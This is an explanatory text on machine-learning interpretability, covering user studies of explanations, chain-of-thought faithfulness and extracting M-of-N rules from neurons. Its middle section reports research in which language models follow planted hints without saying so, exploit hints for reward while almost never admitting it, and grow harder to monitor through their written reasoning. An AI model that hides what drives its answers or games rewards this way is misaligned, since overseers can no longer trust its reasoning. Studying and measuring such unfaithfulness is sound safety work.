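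The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights, including the one that caused this error, corrected it less than people with a black box. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how far the two groups departed from the prediction.

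The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note saying that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. A lender could therefore mark unusual applications for its staff, whatever form of the model it shows them.

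Readers can also make mistakes about what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a study of how people read explanations of learning models, warns that readers can draw invalid conclusions even when nobody intends to deceive them. If a lender writes only "we refused you because of a past default", an applicant without a job may conclude that having a job doesn't matter. A test on randomly chosen cases might include few that expose this mistake.

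### Rules that people find convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues separate comprehensibility, which they define much as Muggleton's group does, from plausibility, the likelihood that a user accepts a model as an explanation. Their example of a rule that anyone can use but nobody would believe is that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones.

Developers often assume that shorter rules are better on both counts. To test this for plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers pairs of rules, one long and one short, that were about equally accurate and general. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell alone, while the long rule used its gill size, stalk surface, single ring and spore color. Workers made 1,002 comparisons. They tended to prefer the longer rule when the rules were about mushrooms or the quality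 of life in cities, and showed no clear preference when the rules were about films or traffic accidents.

Longer rules may be more convincing because they give a fuller description. "It has a trunk" is enough to distinguish an elephant from other animals, but it leaves out most of what elephants are like. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

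People may also prefer longer rules because they misread "and". In "she invited friends and colleagues", the word joins two groups, so the guests can include friends who are not colleagues. In a rule, "and" restricts the conclusion to cases that meet both conditions. A reader who confuses the two uses will think that each added condition widens a rule, when it can only narrow it. The researchers repeated the experiment with an entrance quiz that tested this point. The share of workers who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

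These failure rates matter for any system whose explanations are rules. The loan rule has only two conditions, joined by "and", but some applicants may still think that either a job or a clean record is enough.

Showing people a rule's statistics doesn't necessarily help them judge it. When workers could see how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered, they favored the rules with the higher success rate and ignored the number of films. A rule that is right for 29 of 55 films therefore looks slightly better than one right for 518 of 995, although the second figure is much more reliable.

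A reader can also understand an explanation and reject it. Baskar and colleagues count this as evidence that the explanation was intelligible, as they do when the reader confirms it or performs better because of it. In one example, a system decided that a chest X-ray didn't show Covid and listed five reasons, including a low probability of clouded areas in the lungs. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a clouded area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. The objection is useful evidence because the radiologist had to understand the reasons to see what was missing. A developer learns less from agreement, since an applicant who misreads "and" as "or" may also approve of the loan rule.

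## Systems that explain in words while their workings stay hidden

The radiologist who objected to the X-ray explanation could compare it with the scan, but nobody could tell from the scan whether the five listed reasons had actually led the system to its answer. Every comprehensible system with hidden workings has this problem. The most prominent of these are now language models that write out their reasoning. Experiments show that the written reasoning often omits something that changed the answer, although it can still reveal a lot about what the model did.

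### One photograph, two explanations

Suppose the network gives the factory photograph from Doran and colleagues the labels "machine", "pipe" and "worker", along with the answer "factory". It doesn't explain how the labels support the answer, so the user has to infer the connection from background knowledge.

Two users can therefore explain the same answer differently. Someone who has worked on an assembly line may think the network answered "factory" because of the workers beside the machines, while an engineer who designs refineries may think it was because of the pipes. The first user would expect the same answer for a school workshop full of people using machines, and the second would expect it for an unstaffed refinery. Both explanations fit the photograph equally well, and both are wrong if the network was responding to the lighting. Doran and colleagues warn that leaving explanations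 to users in this way can be dangerous.

Besold and Uckelman argue that some of this variation is unavoidable. The answer to why a car is red could be that it reflects light of certain wavelengths or that the dealer had no other color, depending on who is asking and why. On their account, a reason explains something to a person if it is relevant to the question, lets the person act in a more informed way and is at least roughly true. The labels may meet the first two conditions for both users. But they provide no evidence about the network, so they can't show whether the users' explanations of it are roughly true.

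### Reasoning that a language model writes out

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each from the text so far. Developers can prompt or train it to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. A reader who knows some geometry can follow this without knowing anything about the model's weights.

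The written steps can influence the answer because the model processes them again when it calculates the next token. But it also processes the question again and may get the answer from the question instead. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model writes that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm and then, without comment, adds 13 cm to the other two sides. The final answer is correct even though it doesn't follow from the written steps.

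Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. This is more demanding than fidelity, which only compares a description's answers with the model's. Barez and colleagues set three conditions for faithfulness: the steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and the text must include all the relevant causes. The first condition seems out of place, because a model that adds 5, 12 and 13 wrongly and writes down exactly how it did so has still described its reasoning accurately. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also suggests separating soundness from faithfulness, since it found no consistent link, across models and sets of questions, between how faithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct.

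Training doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning is faithful either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that developers judge the reasoning by the answer it leads to, and a model can reach that answer without following the steps it wrote.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can directly compare the text with everything that happens inside a large model. Researchers instead change the input in a known way and check whether the text reports the change. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical version of the test:

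1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = switched cases that acknowledge the hint / all switched cases

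If a model answers B without a hint and C with it, but its explanation gives only chemical reasons for C, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In an influential early study described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used a subtler cue, reordering the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position but never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When the cue favored wrong answers, the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%.

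These models had not been trained with rewards for long reasoning, a method that came later. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two models that had been, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. According to Young's summary, the unfaithful texts were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate openness. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the texts only modestly more faithful. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their texts mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

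Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Across 498 questions and six types of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that the new test defined acknowledgment more broadly.

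The definition matters a great deal, because Young scored the same texts in two ways and got different results.

| Hint | Scored by Claude Sonnet 4 | Scored by phrase search, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
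| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search accepted any text containing a phrase such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three language models checked only the remaining texts. Claude Sonnet 4 instead judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds passes the search but can fail Claude's stricter test. This probably explains why the professor's opinion has the highest rate in one column and the second-lowest in the other.

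Users may also see less than the researchers do. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to it. The words appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Anyone who read only the final answer would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. Some providers publish a summary instead of the full reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that summarizing can remove hesitation and corrections and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

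Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study in which a model could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A user who asked only one of these questions would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful text with incomplete text. A network performs many calculations in parallel, and no short text can list them all. For the three small models they tested, the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. In one of their other checks on the same texts, they replaced the text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it even without mentioning the hint. When the hint was a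 professor's opinion, this happened in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for one model, but less often for the other two.

They also had each model write many texts for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that much of the missing information would appear if the model had more room. But even if each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

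1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally reads one text. With hints in metadata or marked by black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful text is reasonable, but an omission can still be harmful, depending on what is missing. If a language model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode and its text covers only income, the text may count as merely incomplete, but the applicant learns nothing about the actual reason.

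### When the model needs the text

A stronger defense of written reasoning is that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint in the text. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes a test with harder hints. METR gave three models mathematics questions that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with hints to the answers. The simplest hints stated the answer, while others took some work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

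METR counted a text as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. By this standard, a text that says the numbers came from a dream still passes if it includes the calculation. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed. Even in these runs, the models didn't reliably acknowledge the clue, so the result shows that their working was visible, not that they honestly stated where the answer came from. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

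A language model that read the questions and the reasoning, but not the clues, detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, but also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which a model had solved the problem properly. If only 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, it would flag about 10 runs correctly and 38 wrongly. Such a detector is useful for choosing which runs to examine, but a flag alone wouldn't establish that a model had used a clue.

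He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, explain mathematically why some tasks require written steps. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. To perform more steps in sequence, the model has to write tokens and process them again. He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation with a fixed number of steps can reach, and prove that

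accuracy without the content of the text ≤ ceiling of the task

One of their tasks is to combine a long list of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. There are 60 possible results, and for long lists they put the maximum accuracy without written steps at 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Small models that wrote down the running result after each item solved lists of every tested length. When the researchers erased this text, the models did no better than chance. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the text reduced the accuracy of larger models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

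The proof shows that the text is necessary, but not that it must be readable or faithful. On the mathematics problems, the models did just as well when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the reasoning. The models could still pick out the answer, although a person could hardly follow an argument in that order.

A model with more layers can also do more before it needs to write anything. In the same experiments, models without written steps handled longer lists when they had more layers. Developers already report that written reasoning has become a less reliable guide. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that its reasoning is harder to use for detecting what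 the model is doing. It can also do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. METR's near-perfect results came from 2025 models on tasks those models couldn't do without writing, so the results may apply to less of what the newest models do.

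### What a reader can learn from the text

Even where the text affects the answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models 50 times from each point in their reasoning and measured

importance of a step = chance of the same final answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have misread the problem, and later that it might have misplaced point A. The second remark raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%, while the first made no difference, though the two look equally important. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best result the data allowed.

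Readers can also accept reasoning that is wrong. Li and colleagues describe a model's mistaken report of a security flaw in a program. According to the report, hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in memory, would make the program reserve too little space. All three language models acting as judges accepted the analysis, although they had a reference answer. Human experts rejected it because every function involved stops at the same null character. On 59 cases, the judges got both the overall verdict and the details right 42% of the time, while a rule that called every analysis correct would have scored 53%.

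Explanations can still help people or programs predict a model's behavior, which is part of understanding it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared predictions of models' behavior made with and without the models' own explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, so they are worth reading, but even the best corrected only about a third of the mistakes made without them.

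### Adding a reasoning engine

Doran and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2017. They argued that interpretable and comprehensible systems allow people to construct explanations but don't provide explanations themselves. A "truly explainable" system would add a reasoning engine, a program that draws logical conclusions, and a knowledge base, a store of facts about how things are related. In the factory example, the engine could reason as follows:

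- The labels are "machine", "pipe" and "worker".
- According to the knowledge base, a hall where workers operate machines is usually a factory.
- The photograph therefore probably shows a factory, which agrees with the network's answer.

This gives the assembly worker and the refinery engineer the same explanation, and they can inspect each step. It can also expose some errors. If the network had answered "kitchen", the engine might find no connection between the labels and the answer and could warn the user.

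But the engine's conclusion is about factories, and the user wanted to know about the network. If the network relied on the lighting, the argument about workers and machines is still valid, but it doesn't explain the network's answer. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) has an example that shows the difference, although the paper uses it for another purpose. Two kinds of points on a blank chart look randomly mixed until someone draws a world map underneath and one kind turns out to be port cities. A knowledge base with that map could explain the pattern perfectly. But if a network had memorized the coordinates of each point, it would have used no information about ports, and the explanation would be wrong about how the network worked.

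Like the radiologist, a user may understand the engine's explanation well enough to dispute it and object, for example, that the "pipe" is a handrail. But the user can't tell from the photograph whether the label influenced the answer. To find out, someone has to run a version of the hint test by editing the workers out of the picture and checking whether the network still answers "factory".

Someone also has to write the knowledge base and decide whether workers or pipes count as evidence of a factory, a choice the two users would otherwise make themselves. If Besold and Uckelman are right that no single answer is guaranteed to explain a decision to everyone, the engine would also need to adapt its explanation to the user.

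A more thorough solution is to let the engine produce the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program gives the answer. For the triangle, the program would calculate √(5² + 12²) and add the three sides. The answer then follows from the visible steps. How the model translates the question remains hidden, and if it turned 12 into 13, the program would solve the wrong problem, but the user can check the program against the question. Young notes that the method doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols.

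The same design for the photograph would deduce "factory" only from the labels, so the picture could affect the answer only through them. The explanation would be faithful from the labels onward, but how the network arrived at "worker" would be as obscure as before. The design moves the problem to the symbols, and the problem becomes smaller if people can check each symbol independently. A lender can check "past default" against its records, but it cannot check a label like "unreliable" this way.

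Doran and colleagues suggest building on research that extracts symbolic rules from neural networks. If the rules accurately describe what the neurons compute, the engine can reason about the network's calculation instead of relying on labels whose connection to the answer is unknown.

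## How one neuron is turned into a rule

A neuron with hundreds of inputs has too many cases to write out, so methods for larger neurons work from the weights instead. In 1993 Towell and Shavlik compared an exhaustive search called SUBSET with their own method, MofN, which groups similar weights. A 2020 version lets the user choose how much fidelity to give up for a simpler rule.

### Treating a neuron as a switch

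Towell and Shavlik assume that every neuron in a trained network is either on, with an output near 1, or off, with an output near 0. But a logistic neuron can also produce values in between. For example, it outputs only 0.73 when its total input exceeds the threshold by 1. Multiplying the excess by 5 before applying the logistic function makes the curve steeper and closer to a step, which raises this output to 0.99.

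If the inputs are also on or off, each one adds either its full weight or nothing. The task is then to find the combinations of active inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold. An input with a positive weight can only help to turn the neuron on, so it appears in a rule as a plain condition, such as "has a job". An input with a negative weight appears negated, as in "has no past default".

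Towell and Shavlik also assume that training leaves the meaning of each neuron largely unchanged. They build their networks from existing rules, so each neuron starts with a name that the extracted rule can use.

### The SUBSET search

SUBSET looks for sets of inputs that guarantee that the neuron is on, whatever the remaining inputs are:

1. Find the sets of positively weighted inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold.
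2. For each of these, find the smallest sets of negatively weighted inputs that would bring the total back down.
3. Write a rule requiring every input in the positive set to be on and at least one input in each negative set to be off.
4. Delete any rule that a more general rule already covers.

The loan neuron has weights of 2 for a job, −3 for a past default and 1 for savings, and its threshold is 1.5. A job is enough to reach the threshold, with or without savings, but savings alone are not. A past default keeps the total below the threshold even for someone with a job and savings. The search therefore produces "job and no past default" and "job, savings and no past default", then deletes the second rule because the first covers it. This leaves the correct rule, which doesn't depend on savings, without anyone having to write out all eight combinations of inputs.

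The difficulty is that the number of sets doubles with each extra input. One of Towell and Shavlik's DNA networks has 228 inputs, and a neuron linked to all of them would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸ sets. Programmers therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano, who published an early version in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules per neuron, but with such a limit the rules can miss some cases in which the neuron is on.

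Later researchers found faster ways to search for rules in a single neuron. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) start from one prediction and find a set of inputs that guarantees it, from which no input can be removed without losing the guarantee. This takes roughly as long as sorting the weights. They can then list further sets, with a limited delay between one and the next.

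Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, convert the whole neuron into an exact diagram of yes/no questions. In their example, a neuron is on when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. If C is off, either A or B is enough, and if C is on, the neuron needs both. This conversion is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every set of weights. But if the weights are whole numbers, a program can go through the inputs one by one and remember only the running total, which many combinations share. The work then grows with

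n × W

where W is the sum of the sizes of the weights and the threshold. By rounding the weights, Shi and colleagues could handle hundreds of inputs, when earlier work had managed only dozens.

Even a faster search may produce too many rules to read. If a neuron has 20 inputs with a weight of 1 each and a threshold of 9.5, any ten inputs turn it on. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten inputs out of 20, and none of the resulting rules is redundant. Simple searches are still practical for small neurons. AIhub describes a network layer called TELL, for which a program lists every set of weights that adds up to more than the threshold.

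### M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often repeated one pattern. Suppose that B, C and D have weights of 1, E has a weight of −1, and the threshold is 1.5. SUBSET returns four rules:

- B, C and D
- B, C and not E
- B, D and not E
- C, D and not E

All four rules can be written as the single M-of-N rule "3 of {B, C, D, not E}", which means that at least three of the conditions are true. The neuron with 20 equal weights can be written as just "10 of 20". Ordinary rules are special cases of M-of-N rules. For example, "2 of {job, no past default}" requires both conditions, and "1 of {A, B}" means A or B. The neuron in Shi and colleagues' example is on when 2 of {A, B, not C} are true.

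*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) uses a broader definition that also allows "exactly M" and "at most M". One neuron can compute "at most M" if it has negative weights. It can't generally compute "exactly M", because an input that helps turn the neuron on can't also turn it off once enough others are active.

### The six steps of MofN

The MofN method aims to produce such rules without looking through every set of inputs:

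1. Group links with similar weights by repeatedly merging the two closest groups, until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Drop the groups that don't affect whether the neuron is on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, using a steeper activation function so that neurons act more like switches.
5. Write each neuron as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
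6. Replace the weights with plain counts where possible. If this would take more than five rules, leave the weighted rule as it is.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the steps in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* with a neuron that has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three weights are close to 6 (6.2, 6.0 and 6.0) and four are close to 1 (1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2). Grouping and averaging them gives three weights of 6.1, for inputs A, C and F, and four of 1.1.

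The third step drops the four small weights. With one large input and all four small ones, the total is

6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5

which is below 10.9. Two large inputs give 12.2 without any help. The small inputs therefore never change the result, and the rule is "2 of {A, C, F}". Any threshold from 10.5 up to just under 12.2 would give the same rule. With a threshold of 10, however, one large input and all four small ones would also turn the neuron on, so the small group would have to stay.

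A person can check this rule against the original weights with two sums. The smallest total with two large inputs is 12.0, which is above the threshold, and the largest total with only one is 10.6, which is below it, so the rule is right for all 128 combinations of inputs. However, Wurm proves that checking whether an M-of-N rule holds for a whole network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample quickly shows that a rule is false, but no known method can quickly confirm every true rule.

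Some neurons have several groups that matter. In another of Towell and Shavlik's examples, the neuron is on when

10.0 < 5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z)

The table gives the totals for up to two true conditions in the first group. With three or four, the total is always above 15.

| True of B, C, D, E | None of X, Y, Z | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
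| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 (on) |
| 1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 12.1 (on) | 15.6 (on) |
| 2 | 10.2 (on) | 13.7 (on) | 17.2 (on) | 20.7 (on) |

Each row shows how many of X, Y and Z the neuron needs, which gives three rules without weights:

- 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- X, Y and Z

SUBSET would need 19 rules for the same neuron: six for the first line, 12 for the second and one for the third. The first line holds by a narrow margin, since two conditions from the first group add up to 10.2 and the threshold is 10.0. If retraining the bias had raised the threshold to 10.3, two of these conditions would not have been enough by themselves.

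### What grouping can lose

MofN is much faster than SUBSET because its work grows roughly with the cube of the number of links, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. However, averaging the weights can erase real differences between them. Suppose a neuron has only the three large weights, 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, for inputs A, C and F, and a threshold of 12.1. A and either of the other inputs total 12.2, which turns the neuron on, but C and F total only 12.0, which does not. Once the three weights are equal, no threshold can separate these pairs. The closest M-of-N rule, "2 of {A, C, F}", is wrong when C and F are on and A is off.

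The third step, which includes two tests, can also go wrong. The first test is the calculation that removed the four small weights, and it would also remove savings from the loan model. The second is a shortcut based on the training examples. The program switches off one group at a time and drops the group if the result stays the same for every example. If no past borrower had both a job and a default, switching off the default would not change any result, so the program would drop it. The resulting rule, "job", would match the neuron on every training example but still be wrong about the next applicant with a job and a past default.

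Towell and Shavlik concede that a single SUBSET rule is often easier to understand than a single MofN rule, which may contain weights. But they expect a full set of MofN rules to be easier to understand than a full set of SUBSET rules because it is much shorter. They also limit MofN to networks built from existing rules, since ordinary training doesn't sort weights into such neat groups.

### Balancing error and complexity

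Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, dispense with grouping. They try many M-of-N rules for the same neuron and keep the one with the lowest loss:

loss = error + β × complexity

The error is 1 minus the rule's fidelity to the neuron:

error = (1 / number of cases) × Σ |rule's answer − neuron's answer|

The user sets β, which, like λ in Søgaard's formula, expresses how much brevity is worth.

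To measure complexity, Odense and d'Avila Garcez expand the rule into a list of alternatives. For example, "2 of {A, C, F}" becomes "A and C, or A and F, or C and F", which has three alternatives with two conditions each. In general, an M-of-N rule has (N choose M) alternatives with M conditions each. They take the logarithm of the total and divide it by the logarithm of the longest expansion possible with the neuron's n inputs:

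complexity = log(M × (N choose M)) / log(k × (n choose k))

Here k is (n + 1)/2, rounded up. For a neuron with seven inputs, a 4-of-7 rule has the longest expansion, with 35 × 4 = 140 conditions. The complexity of "2 of {A, C, F}" is therefore log 6 / log 140, or about 0.36.

#### Which rules to try

A neuron with 25 inputs has more than 400 million possible M-of-N rules, even when the sign of each weight determines which conditions are negated. Odense and d'Avila Garcez sort the inputs by the size of their weights and consider only rules that use the first N inputs on the list. This leaves 325 rules, plus "always on" and "always off". The number of rules grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially, and a computer can test them in parallel.

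In the loan model, the past default comes first because −3 is the largest weight, followed by the job and then savings. Besides "always approve", which is wrong in six of the eight cases, the search has seven candidates:

| Rule | Error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0.25 | 0 |
| No past default | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 of {no past default, job} | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 of {no past default, job} | 0 | 0.39 |
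| 1 of {no past default, job, savings} | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 2 of {no past default, job, savings} | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 of {no past default, job, savings} | 0.13 | 0.61 |

The correct rule has the lowest loss when β is below about 0.65. Above that value, "always refuse" and "no past default" tie for the lowest loss, although neither describes the lender's policy.

*Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) proves that sorting inputs by weight finds the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are on or off and every combination is equally common. Real inputs rarely meet these conditions. Among the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, only 20 had both a job and a past default, so the rule "job" would have an error of 0.02 and a complexity of 0. The search never tries this rule because past default has the larger weight.

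On several small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search with CORELS, a program that finds the best rules its settings allow. At similar levels of complexity, their rules were at most about three percentage points less accurate. In one comparison, their search took a second and CORELS took half an hour.

#### Deciding when a neuron is on

Many neurons in modern networks can output any number in a range, so somebody has to choose the value at which they count as on. An average can be a poor choice if most outputs lie close together. Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose the value that reveals the most about the network's final answer. They measure this by information gain, the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty. If a share p of the cases has the answer yes, the uncertainty in bits is

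−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Odense's thesis demonstrates the calculation on a tiny network with three examples.

| Example | First input | Second input | Hidden neuron | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | no |

Two of the three answers are yes, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. Counting the hidden neuron as on when its value is 0 or more perfectly separates the yes answers from the no answers. This reduces the uncertainty to zero, so the gain is 0.92 bits.

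The program then splits each input in the same way, this time to predict whether the hidden neuron is on. Splitting the second input at 1 does this perfectly. Splitting the first input at 1 isolates the second example but leaves one "on" and one "off" example together, for a gain of only 0.25 bits.

Other systems choose the threshold differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes NeSyFOLD, which extracts rules from image networks and calculates a threshold for each image-pattern detector from the average strength of its responses and how much they vary. Every method has to set the point at which a neuron counts as "on" before a rule can describe it, and the rule loses the distinction between a weak and a strong response.

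### Neuron 96

Odense and d'Avila Garcez demonstrate the whole procedure on a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. Each feature in its first hidden layer has 784 neurons, and each neuron takes input from a different patch of 5 by 5 pixels. For one feature, they chose neuron 96 because it was the most informative about the network's answer. They counted it as on when its output was at least 0.0004.

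They then looked for rules about the 25 pixels in the neuron's patch. Each condition requires a pixel to be above a certain value, or below a certain value if its weight is negative. As they raised the penalty on complexity, the best rule shrank from requiring 5 of 13 conditions to requiring 3 of 4, and finally to a single pixel.

| Rule | Error | Alternatives when expanded | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
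| 5 of 13 | 0.025 | 1,287 | 0.49 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |

The paper prints these errors with percent signs, as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they are almost certainly proportions, so the rules are wrong in about 2.5%, 4.3% and 13% of cases. Elsewhere the paper gives an error of "0.013%" for a kind of rule that its table lists as about 98.7% accurate. In a similar example in Odense's thesis, an error of 0.061 corresponds to an accuracy of 93.9%.

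The 3-of-4 rule is a good compromise because it drops nine of the 13 conditions and adds less than two percentage points of error. It has the lowest loss of these three rules for any β between about 0.05 and 0.63. A similar example in the thesis, neuron 335, shows that one pixel is sometimes not nearly enough. The best rules for that neuron had errors of 0.061 (3 of 6), 0.077 (2 of 4), 0.100 (2 of 3) and 0.330 (1 of 1).

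An accurate rule for neuron 96 still explains little about how the network recognizes clothes. The neuron's split has an information gain of only 0.015, while telling ten equally common kinds of clothing apart takes about 3.3 bits. The conditions also refer to the brightness of single pixels, which mean little to a user. (Results for deeper layers were mixed, and the final layer was usually the easiest to describe.)

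### Whether a long expansion makes a rule hard

A person can apply the 5-of-13 rule by counting how many of the 13 conditions are true, without writing out its 1,287 alternatives. The complexity formula is nevertheless based on those alternatives. A 13-of-13 rule takes as many checks but has only one alternative. Its complexity is 0.14, about the same as the 3-of-4 rule's.

Odense defends the expansion as a common language for comparing rules, and notes that any shorter notation for M-of-N rules would apply to all of them. But writing the rules as "M of N" would shorten a 5-of-13 rule a great deal and a 13-of-13 rule not at all. Odense also concedes that complexity is only a rough guide to interpretability, and that researchers have to test whether a particular audience understands the rules.

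Doctors already use a rule of this kind to diagnose major depression. According to *DSM-5 Criteria and Depression Severity*, the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 has doctors score each of nine symptoms as 0 or 1 and add the scores. A diagnosis requires at least five symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest. Doctors can apply this rule without listing the 227 combinations of symptoms that qualify.

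The number of combinations in a rule's expansion is a better measure of how hard it is to describe what the matching cases have in common than of how hard it is to check one case. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* counts roughly 1,000 combinations of symptoms that qualify for a diagnosis of depression, because some symptoms can take opposite forms, such as sleeping too little or too much. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have no symptoms in common. The rule therefore makes it easy to decide whether a patient qualifies but hard to picture a typical patient. Similarly, a developer can easily check whether a 5-of-13 rule applies to an image patch, but will struggle to describe what all the matching patches have in common.

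Experiments also suggest that no single count can measure how hard a rule is to use. In the user studies reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people checked whether an output agreed with an explanation, and some kinds of added complexity slowed them down much more than others. Towell and Shavlik likewise note that negated conditions make rules harder to evaluate, but the 2020 formula treats "not E" and "E" alike.

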